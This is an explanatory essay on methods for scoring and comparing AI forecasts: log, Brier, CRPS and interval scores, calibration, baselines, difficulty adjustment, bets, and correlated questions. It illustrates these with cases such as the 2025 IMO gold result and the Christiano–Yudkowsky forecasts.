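The difference between two forecasters' log scores also measures the evidence for one over the other. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probability one forecaster gave to the actual outcome than the other did. The statistician I. J. Good pointed this out in 1952 and called the difference the weight of evidence, as Gneiting and Raftery recount. If a reader found the two forecasters equally credible beforehand and the ratio is 4, the odds should now be 4 to 1 in favor of the one who gave the outcome more probability.

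Ratios from separate questions can be multiplied, which is the same as adding log scores. But if one technical advance settles five benchmark questions at once, multiplying the five ratios counts the same surprise five times.

### The Olympiad forecasts

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts in the field put it at 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI systems reached gold level in July 2025.

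| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given | 2.3% | 8.6% | 6.3 points apart |
| Brier score | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 | 0.12 apart |
| Log score | ln 0.023 = −3.77 | ln 0.086 = −2.45 | 1.32 apart |
| Likelihood ratio | | | 0.086 / 0.023 = 3.7 |

Both groups did terribly on the Brier score, though the experts did slightly better. The experts have a clear lead on the log score because they gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability. A reader who began with 50% credence in each group would raise the experts' share to 79% after this one question.

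The gap between the groups looks so different under the two scores because the Brier score depends on a forecast's distance from the truth, while the difference in log scores depends on the ratio of the two forecasts. Both groups were more than 90 percentage points from the truth, so the 6.3 points between them made little difference to their Brier scores. But 8.6% is almost four times 2.3%, so their log scores differed much more. If the forecasts had been 50% and 56.3%, also 6.3 points apart, the Brier gap would have been half as large (0.06) and the log gap about a tenth as large (0.12).

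Over many questions, though, the two rules agree more closely than the table suggests. If no AI had won gold, the superforecasters would have scored better by 0.007 on the Brier score and 0.067 on the log score. One surprise like this cancels the advantage they would gain from about 17 questions where the event doesn't happen under the Brier score, or about 20 under the log score. Forecasts of 8.6% beat forecasts of 2.3% on the average Brier score if such events happen more than 5.5% of the time. For the log score, the threshold is 4.8%.

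The Brier and log scores treat probabilities very close to zero differently. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says one in a million. A single event cancels the advantage the second forecaster gains from about 200 non-events under the Brier score, and from more than 900 under the log score. This matters for AI because some forecasters give tiny probabilities, and their log scores then depend heavily on whether they wrote 0.1% or 0.001%, a distinction few people can draw reliably. A grader can announce in advance that she will treat anything below 0.1% as 0.1%. This prevents an infinite penalty when someone gives 0% to an event that happens, but it removes the incentive for people whose real belief is below 0.1% to report it exactly.

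Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. Suppose one forecaster puts 65% on the correct answer to each of ten questions, while a second puts 99.9% on the correct answer to nine of them and 0.1% on the correct answer to the tenth. The second has the better average Brier score (0.10 against 0.12), but the first has the better average log score (−0.43 against −0.69). A grader should therefore choose the rule before looking at the results, or publish both scores.

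### Scoring a forecast of a number

Many AI forecasts concern a quantity, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue. The forecaster may give a full probability distribution, and the usual way to score it is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of x or less. The term 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the actual result y was at or below x, and 0 if it wasn't. The integrand is the Brier score for the question "Will the result be x or less?" The integral adds up those scores over every possible x, and a lower total is better.

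Suppose a forecaster thinks a model is equally likely to score 60, 70 or 80 on a benchmark, and it scores 80. For each point between 60 and 70, she gave a 1/3 probability that the score would be no higher, which adds 10 × (1/3)² = 1.11 to her CRPS. Between 70 and 80, that probability was 2/3, which adds 10 × (2/3)² = 4.44. Her CRPS is therefore about 5.6 points. If she had predicted only the number 70, her CRPS would have been her absolute error, 10 points. This lets us compare people who give distributions with people who give one number.

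Unlike the log score, the CRPS gives credit for near misses. Suppose a second forecaster gives equal chances to 20, 50 and 80. Both forecasters put a third on the right answer, so their log scores are identical, but the second one's CRPS is 16.7. Giving credit for being close seems sensible for benchmark scores, because they are somewhat arbitrary.

The log score for a continuous distribution depends on the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the exact result. When only certain results are possible, forecasters can exploit this by putting artificial spikes in the curve at those values. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting challenge in which the scoring rule encouraged entrants to do this. The same trick would work for forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores, because a single run on 500 problems can only produce multiples of 0.2%.

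Metaculus used the CRPS to score forecasts on 88 resolved AI questions with numerical answers. The median forecast of its users scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly over the allowed range. The platform's own weighted forecast, which favours people with good records and pushes the result towards the extremes, did slightly worse than the median, at 0.103. It was further behind on the log score. Users had been overconfident on some of the questions with the worst scores, and pushing those forecasts further towards the extremes made their scores worse.

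A CRPS is in the units of the question, so a grader can't average percentage points with billions of dollars. Metaculus rescaled each question so that its allowed range ran from 0 to 1. This lets a grader average the scores, but whoever chooses the range has some influence over the score, because the same error counts for less when the range is wider.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, a grader groups the resolved forecasts by stated probability and compares that probability with how often the events in each group happened.

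Checking calibration requires many forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent predictions at 80% will see six or fewer come true about one time in eight. In the Metaculus review, the users' median forecast on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI had an average Brier score of 0.207, a record someone had described as "near chance". Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a worse score than that on any question whose real probability lies between 30% and 70%. That expected score is the q(1 − q) term from the algebra above. In simulations that assumed the users' forecasts were perfectly calibrated, their score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. So the record was better than chance, but 64 questions were too few to establish whether the users were well calibrated.

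Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose five of ten events happen. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another says 80% for five of the events, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her score is 0.16, because she separated likely events from unlikely ones. Waghmare and Ziegel give a general formula for this:

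average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty, here 0.25, is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall frequency. Discrimination, 0.09 for the second forecaster, is the improvement that comes from telling the events apart. A track record that reports only calibration omits discrimination.

### Checking ranges

Forecasters often give a range instead of a full distribution. An 80% range should contain the true value 80% of the time. If a person's 80% ranges contain it much less often, the person is overconfident and the ranges are too narrow; ranges that nearly always contain it are too wide.

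Respondents to the AI Digest survey could add 80% ranges to their forecasts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* counts how many of the ranges held the actual result:

| Question | Valid ranges | Share that held the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld (computer chores) | 127 | 85.8% |
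| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern about technology | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | 111 | 57.7% |

Overall, about 77% of the 906 ranges contained the result, which is close to the target. But there were only seven results, and the respondents' errors were linked. When revenue grew much faster than most people expected, dozens of ranges missed at once. The 57.7% figure shows that many respondents were too confident about revenue, but not that they're overconfident in general. To judge one person, a grader would need that person's ranges on several dozen questions that don't all depend on the same development.

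The grader should also note whether the results that miss a range fall above or below it. In a contest the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, results on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell in "the far right tail" of the forecasters' distributions, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If nearly all the misses are above the range, the forecasters expected too little progress, and wider ranges would only partly fix that.

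A forecaster who knows that only coverage counts can cheat. She can give absurdly wide ranges on eight questions and absurdly narrow ones on two, and reach 80% without knowing anything. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score, a proper rule that charges for width as well as for misses. For an 80% range, and with lower numbers better, it works out as

interval score = width + 10 × (distance by which the result fell outside)

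A range's score is its width plus a penalty if the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The penalty is the distance by which the range missed, multiplied by 2 and divided by the stated chance of a miss. An 80% range has a 0.2 chance of a miss, so the distance is multiplied by 10. If a benchmark result is 73, a range of 60 to 75 scores 15 and a range of 40 to 80 scores 40. A range of 50 to 70 misses by only 3 but scores 20 + 10 × 3 = 50, which is worse than the wider range of 40 to 80.

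In a simulation with 100,000 forecasts, Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of producing 95% ranges. With all three, the ranges contained the outcome almost exactly 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest ranges on average did not get the best interval score, because it gave its narrowest ranges, sometimes a single point, when the outcome was least predictable.

### Dated paths and the pace ratio

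Some forecasts, such as *AI 2027*, predict a value for each date. Actual progress may follow the predicted path but more slowly, and the pace ratio measures this. A grader finds the date for which the forecast predicted today's actual value, then divides the predicted time to reach that value by the time that has actually passed. A ratio of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted.

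Suppose someone predicts that a company's annual revenue will double every six months, from $10 billion in January to $40 billion a year later. At the end of that year, revenue is actually $20 billion. The prediction was $20 billion after six months, so the pace ratio is 6/12, or 0.5.

The ratio depends on the shape of the path drawn between the forecast's dated points. If the forecaster gave only the two endpoints and the grader joins them with a straight line, $20 billion is a third of the way from $10 billion to $40 billion, and the ratio falls to 0.33. An exponential curve is better for anything that grows by a roughly constant percentage. Neither shape may fit a benchmark near its maximum, where scores level off. For one of METR's time-horizon measures, the AI Futures Project got a ratio of 1.04 against one reference curve and 0.66 against another, which it had originally published with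 an error.

The starting value matters as much. Suppose the company later corrects its January revenue to $8 billion. Its revenue therefore grew 2.5-fold during the year, which would take about eight months at the predicted rate, so the ratio is 0.66. Measured against the original path, the ratio is still 0.5. Both answers are defensible. The first compares growth rates, and the second also penalizes the forecaster for the wrong starting value. The AI Futures Project faced this problem when it lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research at the start of its scenario. It said the change arguably made the grade unfairly harsh, because its estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for the beginning of the year.

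The average of ratios over many predictions depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 quantities that the AI Futures Project graded concerned computing power, so it averaged within categories first to keep computing power from dominating. This produced a lower overall figure than averaging all 15 directly would have.

A pace ratio also doesn't reflect how confident a forecaster was. Someone who was sure of a path gets the same ratio as someone who presented it as her best guess in a wide range. The ratio is better used to describe how events compare with a scenario than as a score. Projecting it forward is also risky, because it may not stay constant. At a constant ratio of 0.5, a milestone three years along the path would arrive after six years. The AI Futures Project expected slower growth in computing power and research staff, so its adjusted dates were later than simple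 division would give.

### Timelines that haven't resolved

A forecast of human-level AI can be partly scored before the AI arrives, because each year that passes without it is an outcome. Suppose forecaster A gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2025 and forecaster B gave 1%. It didn't arrive. A had given this outcome 90% and B 99%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 in B's favour. A reader who started with even odds between them should now give B about 52%. If the AI had arrived, the ratio would have been 10 in A's favour.

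This asymmetry explains why people with long timelines can feel vindicated every year without gaining much. If A gives 10% to each new year and B gives 1%, B's advantage grows to a factor of 1.6 after five uneventful years and 2.6 after ten. That is evidence for B, but less than a single surprise on the scale of the Olympiad result provides.

The same arithmetic applies to forecasts that are still open. In the 2022 tournament, participants estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' probabilities as 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Five AI experts gave 9%, 46% and 87%. Subtracting one date's figure from the next gives the probability for each period, and from that the possible verdicts:

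| When Bostrom affirms it | Superforecasters | AI experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 1% | 9% | 9 for the experts |
| 2030 to 2050 | 19.5% | 37% | 1.9 for the experts |
| 2050 to 2100 | 54.3% | 41% | 1.3 for the superforecasters |
| After 2100 or never | 25.2% | 13% | 1.9 for the superforecasters |

If the 2030 deadline passes without an affirmation, the superforecasters gain a factor of only 1.09 (0.99/0.91). The experts could win decisively within a few years, but the superforecasters can't win by much even in 2100.

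A forecast that gives only a median can be scored only roughly. Kokotajlo's 2023 median for AI that can do nearly all remote jobs was 2027. If that year ends without it, a rival gains at most a factor of 2 over him, and gains that much only if they had considered it impossible by then. Before that date, the grader would have to guess how Kokotajlo spread the first 50% over the four years, so the score would partly depend on that guess.

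*Situational awareness: a two year scorecard*, which grades Aschenbrenner's predictions, marks AGI by 2027 as "open" and an intelligence explosion in 2027–29 as "pending", and scores neither. That's right for a claim without probabilities, but if a forecaster has given a probability for each year, leaving the whole timeline open discards evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. These would provide much more evidence than waiting, as long as the milestones are related to the final goal.

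People also revise their forecasts before a question resolves. Metaculus scores every version and weights each by how long it stood. If a forecaster says 20% for one month and 60% for the next two, the second score counts twice as much as the first. Forecasters get credit for changing their minds early, but a bad first forecast can be hard to see in the average.

### Words without numbers

Many public predictions use words such as "likely" or "pure fantasy" instead of a probability, so none of the formulas apply to them. The best remedy is to ask the forecaster for a number while the question is still open. Offering a bet can serve the same purpose, since someone who calls an event pure fantasy ought to agree to pay 20 to 1 if it happens.

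If it's too late to ask what the forecaster meant, a grader can try several plausible readings and see whether the conclusion changes. If "pure fantasy" means anything from 0% to 5% and the event happens, the Brier score is between 0.90 and 1, so the forecaster did very badly on any of these readings. The log score could be anywhere from −3.0 to minus infinity, so the grader shouldn't report one. "Likely" is harder to grade because, if it means 55% to 90% and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is between 0.30 and 0.81, which could be a mild error or a serious one.

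Unqualified predictions belong in a separate count of hits and misses, because it would be unfair to score them as claims of certainty. The State of AI Report, for example, never claimed certainty for its 69 predictions. If each were scored as a 100% forecast, with partial hits counted as misses, the average Brier score would be 0.52, about twice as bad as assigning 50% to every prediction.

Some forecasters give a range of probabilities for a single event, such as 0% to 0.02%. For scoring, they need to pick one number. The choice makes almost no difference if the event never happens, but if it does, the log score is −8.5 for a forecast of 0.02% and minus infinity for a forecast of 0%.

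## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A good average score may only mean that a forecaster answered easy questions. Suppose one forecaster takes a hundred events, each with a 5% chance of happening, and says 5% every time. Her expected Brier score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. She has shown no skill, because anyone who knew the overall frequency could have given the same answers. A second forecaster takes events that happen half the time. He sorts them into two equal groups, says 70% for one and 30% for the other, and is right about both frequencies. His expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is 16% better than the 0.25 he would get by always saying 50%. The first forecaster's raw score is much better, even though only the second separated more likely events from less likely ones.

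People who write about AI mostly choose their own questions, and that choice could easily affect their scores more than real differences in ability do. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compares seven language models that forecast the same events. The choice of question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in their Brier scores, and the choice of model for 0.5%. Seven models are too few to estimate the second figure precisely, and human commentators probably differ from each other more than language models do. Even so, a sceptic who lists dramatic things that won't happen this year will tend to get a better raw score than someone who tries to pick which of them will.

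### Skill against a baseline

The simplest remedy is to compare each forecaster with a baseline that needs no skill:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

If the baseline is the overall frequency of the events, the first forecaster's skill is 0 and the second's is 16%, which ranks them correctly. This works only if the baseline is what an unskilled person could have forecast. With a baseline of 50% for every question, the first forecaster's skill would be 81%. The Baseline score in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* has this weakness because it rescales the log score so that a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The first forecaster would average about 71 points and the second about 12.

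Metaculus's 2023 review of its AI questions shows that the choice of questions and baselines can greatly affect a forecaster's apparent record. On all 64 yes-or-no questions, the users' median forecast was 17% better than always saying 50%, and the platform's weighted forecast, with a Brier score of 0.182, was 27% better. The claim that the record was "near chance" had relied on a score of 0.237, or 5% better, which Metaculus traced to a small subset of the questions. On the questions with numerical answers, the median forecast was 44% better than the baseline, and Metaculus concluded that its users did better on those. But that baseline spread probability evenly over the whole allowed range, including results that hardly anyone expected. This is often a worse forecast than 50% on a yes-or-no question, so the 44% isn't comparable with the 17%.

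AI forecasts are usually compared with one of two baselines, "no change" or "the trend continues", and the choice can change the verdict. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, which was $14.4 billion below the actual $30.4 billion. According to the figures in AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the three companies' combined revenue was about $4.7 billion when the survey began. "No change" would therefore have missed by $25.7 billion, and the forecasters' error was 44% smaller. But OpenAI's revenue had grown from $1.3 billion to $3.6 billion in ten months, and Anthropic's was on course to grow tenfold in 15 months. Extending both growth rates to the end of 2025 gives about $25 billion, which misses by less than $6 billion, so the forecasters did much worse than this second baseline.

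Even a sensible baseline doesn't make skill scores fully comparable. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares rain forecasts in a wet place and a dry one. Where it rains on half of all days, the baseline Brier score is 0.25, and where it rains on one day in ten, it is 0.09. Being off by 10 percentage points worsens a forecaster's expected score by 0.01 in either place, which is 4% of the baseline in the wet place and 11% in the dry one. MacKay concludes that "there is no fair way to compare scores in different tournaments" when the events have different frequencies. He adds that the score can stop being proper if the grader calculates the baseline from the same events the forecaster is predicting.

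### Scores on shared questions

If several people answer the same question, its difficulty affects all of them and a grader can subtract it. Metaculus's Peer score is the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's on that question, multiplied by 100. Suppose Ann says 90%, Ben says 60% and Carl says 30%, and the event happens:

| | Log score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | −0.11 | +75 |
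| Ben | −0.51 | +14 |
| Carl | −1.20 | −90 |

The Peer scores on any question add up to zero, apart from rounding. If the question had been so easy that all three said 99%, each would have scored zero. The first forecaster in the opening example would have gained nothing from her 5% forecasts if others had also said 5%.

A Peer score depends on the competition, though. Ben's +14 would have been negative if Carl had not taken part. An average score earned against hobbyists can't be compared with one earned against professionals unless some people compete in both groups. Forecasters can also get a positive score without contributing anything by copying the median of all users' forecasts, which beats most individuals. For this reason, Metaculus hides the median at the start of many tournament questions.

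Forecasters given the same list of questions can still choose which ones to answer. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) standardizes Brier scores on each question by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes the reward for picking easy questions, but a forecaster can still pick questions she knows more about than her competitors. In its tournaments, Metaculus adds up Peer scores and gives zero for a skipped question, so a specialist who answers ten questions well may finish behind a generalist who does fairly well on a hundred. The total is a reasonable basis for awarding prizes but a poor guide to whose forecasts to trust on those ten questions.

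The larger problem is that most well-known AI forecasters never enter such contests. The AI Digest survey is a partial exception because a few researchers, including Cotra, shared their answers, but every question was optional.

### Adjusting for difficulty

ForecastBench, a running contest organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters who answered other questions. It subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, in a formula that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out:

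adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

Half of the questions come from prediction platforms, and the institute measures their difficulty by the Brier score of the platform's own forecast. For the other half, which come from data series such as share prices, it estimates difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered, using a statistical model with a separate effect for each forecaster and each question.

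That model can compare forecasters who answered none of the same questions. Suppose Ann scores 0.10 and Ben 0.15 on one set of questions, and on another set Ben scores 0.25 and Carl 0.22. Ann was 0.05 better than Ben and Carl was 0.03 better than Ben, so the model would put Ann 0.02 ahead of Carl. This assumes that Ben was equally good, relative to the others, on both sets. If the second set covered Ben's specialty, the model would underrate Carl.

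*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The superforecasters had answered in July 2024, and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. The two had no questions in common, and the article describes the comparison as "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, whose forecasts still dated from 2024.

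Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected before and after that announcement. In April, it complained in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the comparison was extrapolated rather than head-to-head. In July, it added in *Not So Fast* that the human figure came from individuals who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but it is right about the extrapolation. The institute concedes that the method grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

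To check how much the extrapolation matters, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the scores on questions from prediction platforms. The superforecasters' Brier score on their 57 resolved questions was 0.0830, which beat the market price's 0.1003 by 0.0173. The leading AI system, from the company Cassi AI, beat the market by 0.0220 on other questions. The 95% intervals for these margins, 0.002 to 0.035 and 0.006 to 0.040, overlap almost completely, so the results are compatible with parity and with a fairly large difference in either direction.

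Dominus also found that the adjustment favors forecasters who got many uncertain questions, because it subtracts the market's whole error. When the market's error was one unit higher on one question than on another, the average forecaster's error was only about two thirds of a unit higher. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would change their score by only about 0.0006.

Adjusted scores can also change when forecasters make no new forecasts. ForecastBench now publishes a Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts, because the average difficulty term in the formula rose as more questions resolved. Index figures are therefore best compared when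 they come from the same day.

Despite these faults, the method is probably better than the alternatives when people answer different questions. Dominus reports a simulation by the institute in which forecasters' true ability was known. The rank correlation with true ability was 0.91 for the adjusted score, 0.81 for the Peer score, 0.78 for a skill score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. But the institute designed the simulation itself, and real forecasters may not behave like simulated ones.

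A grader can compare a prediction from an essay or interview with a prediction market if there is a market price from about the same date. If Marcus's prediction that GPT-5 wouldn't appear in 2024 meant a 10% chance that it would, his Brier score is 0.01, while the January 2024 market price of 76% scores 0.58. He deserves much more credit for that than someone deserves for an easy prediction, such as that copyright lawsuits would continue, which earns almost none even when correct. However, most predictions in essays have no matching price, and even this price is from two months before Marcus's prediction.

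### Converting predictions and filling in missing ones

A grader can sometimes compare forecasts of different things by converting them to the same quantity. Suppose one forecaster gives a median of 40% for the best FrontierMath score, with an 80% range of 25% to 60%, and another gives a 15% chance that the score will exceed 50%. If the upper half of the first forecast follows a bell curve, it implies about a 26% chance of exceeding 50%, which can be compared directly with the second forecaster's 15%. The assumed shape of the curve has little effect on the result near the middle of the range but a large effect in the tails.

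Other conversions depend on a theory about AI. Erdil equated the full automation of remote work with about $20 trillion in annual revenue, which would let a grader compare a revenue forecast with a timeline. But someone who expects automation to cut prices would reject that figure, so the comparison would test Erdil's theory as much as either forecast. Converting between benchmarks has a similar problem, because the past relationship between two benchmarks stops holding when scores on one approach the maximum.

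If only one side made a prediction, a grader can ask what the other side would have said. Habryka's method of writing out the opposite of each prediction is a simple version of this. But people are bad at guessing their opponents' forecasts. In 2021 and 2022, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, looked for questions on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky named events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model and ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, replied that he didn't expect many programmers ever to earn that much, and didn't expect such spending on one model until after humanity had faced the risk of misaligned AI. If a grader had filled in Christiano's forecasts from Yudkowsky's description, Christiano would have been graded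 on predictions he rejected.

The rival should therefore supply the number before the outcome is known. If it is too late for that, a grader can use something the rival published at the time, or else leave the space blank.

### Bets

In a bet, two people answer the same question, with a deadline and usually a judge. Marcus and Brundage, for example, bet on a list of tasks. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes another bet, in which the two sides took their terms from a Metaculus question, dropped its requirement that the AI be open-source, and named someone to settle any disagreement.

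If one person thinks an event has an 8% chance and another thinks 16%, both expect to gain from a bet at any price between the two. At 12%, the second person puts up $12 to win $88. He expects to gain 0.16 × 88 − 0.84 × 12 = $4 on average, and the first person, using her own estimate, also expects to gain $4. Someone certain the event will happen would accept the same terms as someone who says 16%, so the bet reveals less than the probabilities do, and a grader should ask both sides for their probabilities as well.

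People turn down bets for reasons other than doubt. They may dislike gambling, be short of money, or not want their stake tied up for years. A trader on the prediction site Manifold who bet against an AI winning Olympiad gold called the price a steal but complained that the bet would lock up his money. Prices on long-range questions can be wrong for that reason alone. Bets on catastrophe have a bigger problem, because anyone who correctly predicts one can't collect. Christiano was willing to bet that the world economy would double over some four-year period before any AI catastrophe, but he saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

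The result of a bet can also be a poor sample of two people's judgement. When they look for something to bet on, they will pick the point on which they differ most, and one of them may have spoken carelessly about it.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky both give AI catastrophe a substantial probability, but Yudkowsky expects more sudden progress. After a long argument in November 2021, they found one short-term question on which their numbers differed clearly, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. No money was at stake. Christiano published the forecasts in February 2022:

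| Claim about the 2022–2025 Olympiads | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI built beforehand wins gold | 8% | At least 16% | Yes, in 2025 |
| An AI built beforehand solves the hardest problem | 4% | No figure | No |

The table leaves out some ambiguity about what would count. Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI that existed before the contest. Christiano clarified what he meant before the 2025 contest, in a comment on Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to work within the contestants' limit of 4.5 hours a day, and only complete solutions would count. It could write ordinary or computer-checkable proofs, but a company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best. He would have said 10% instead of 8% if the AI could have attempted the 2025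 problems until the end of the year.

In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. OpenAI's model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Christiano confirmed the result, and the Manifold market resolved yes. Because the medal came in July, the dispute about the end of the year made no difference.

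Neither system solved problem 6, which was the hardest under Christiano's definition. His definition normally picked problem 6. It picked problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. The second exception applied in 2024, when problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. A Google system solved problem 6 that year but not problem 3, so it did not solve the hardest problem under his definition. The system also took days, far longer than contestants are allowed.

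Yudkowsky and Christiano both gave a probability for an AI winning gold, and a gold medal without the hardest problem settles that question in Yudkowsky's favour. Yudkowsky gave no probability for an AI solving the hardest problem, so their forecasts can't be compared on that claim. Christiano had written in advance that gold alone would lead him to update in the same direction as a solution to the hardest problem, but somewhat less.

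Christiano had also worked out in advance how much credit each of them would get. If Yudkowsky's figure is taken as exactly 16%, against Christiano's 8%, the likelihood ratio is 16/8 = 2, or one bit, in Yudkowsky's favour if an AI wins gold. If none does, it is 0.92/0.84 = 1.1, or about an eighth of a bit, in Christiano's favour. An AI did win gold, so a reader who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky 67% of the weight. That is a modest gain, and the AI Forecast Ledger's label, "correct prediction", is misleading. Yudkowsky committed himself only to "at least 16%", which is compatible with thinking that gold probably wouldn't happen. He did better than Christiano because he gave it a higher probability. On the similar question in the 2022 tournament, the domain experts gave about the same probability as Christiano, and the superforecasters gave a much lower one.

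Even one bit may overstate what the bet shows about who forecasts better. A commenter on Christiano's post thought a ratio of 1.05 would be more reasonable, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed, writing that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them, while people really want to compare their models of AI progress. Both were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result hardly tests their deeper disagreement. The same result can still be important evidence about AI. Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

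The problems also happened to suit the AI systems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that five of that year's six problems were easy or medium by Olympiad standards, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth was among the three hardest in the same period. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI had already solved, so in Epoch AI's view the medal mostly showed greater reliability. Christiano had allowed for an easy year when he gave gold twice the probability he gave to AI solving the hardest problem. With a more typical set of problems, the same systems might have won silver, and a reader would then have shifted slightly towards him even though the technology was no different.

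Yudkowsky and Christiano had also looked for events that only Yudkowsky thought very unlikely. They found none that would resolve "before the end of days", so Yudkowsky never had to risk much on a confident prediction. Christiano wrote that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better.

### Questions that rise and fall together

A larger set of questions helps only if the questions are fairly independent. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best reported scores in programming, science and mathematics all jumped on the same day. A forecaster with one question in each field would have been right or wrong on all three because of one model, depending on whether they had expected a breakthrough in reasoning or a plateau.

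A standard formula for the effective number of independent observations among n questions is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between the results. For five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2. If one forecaster gave each of the five results twice as much probability as a rival did, multiplying the ratios would make the evidence 32 to 1. Treated as 1.2 observations, it is roughly 2.3 to 1. With a correlation of 0.3 there would be about 2.3 effective observations, and the ratio would be about 5 to 1.

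Correlation between questions also makes it harder to tell skill from luck. Suppose two people's forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points. On a single question with near-even odds, luck moves the difference between their Brier scores by about 0.1 either way. Over 100 independent questions, luck moves the average difference by about 0.01, so MacKay would look for a gap of more than 0.02 before attributing it to skill. If the 100 questions carry only as much information as 25 independent ones, the gap has to exceed 0.04. Hardly any individual AI forecaster has made 25 independent predictions that included probabilities and have resolved.

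AI Digest found that responses to most of its questions were positively correlated, so a person who expected AI to score high in mathematics tended to expect high scores elsewhere. If AI then improves faster than expected, the same people will have more accurate forecasts on nearly every question.

Graders can keep related questions from counting too heavily by grouping them before the results are known, averaging the scores within each group, and then averaging the groups. Metaculus does something similar when it lowers the weight of highly correlated questions in a tournament. Grouping takes judgement, and a grader who does it after the results are known can choose groups that favour one side. Separate groups for questions about benchmarks and revenue would be a reasonable start.

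### Forecasts made on different dates

The same survey shows that forecasts made a few weeks apart can differ greatly. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. At the start, the best FrontierMath score was 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems, which was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts.

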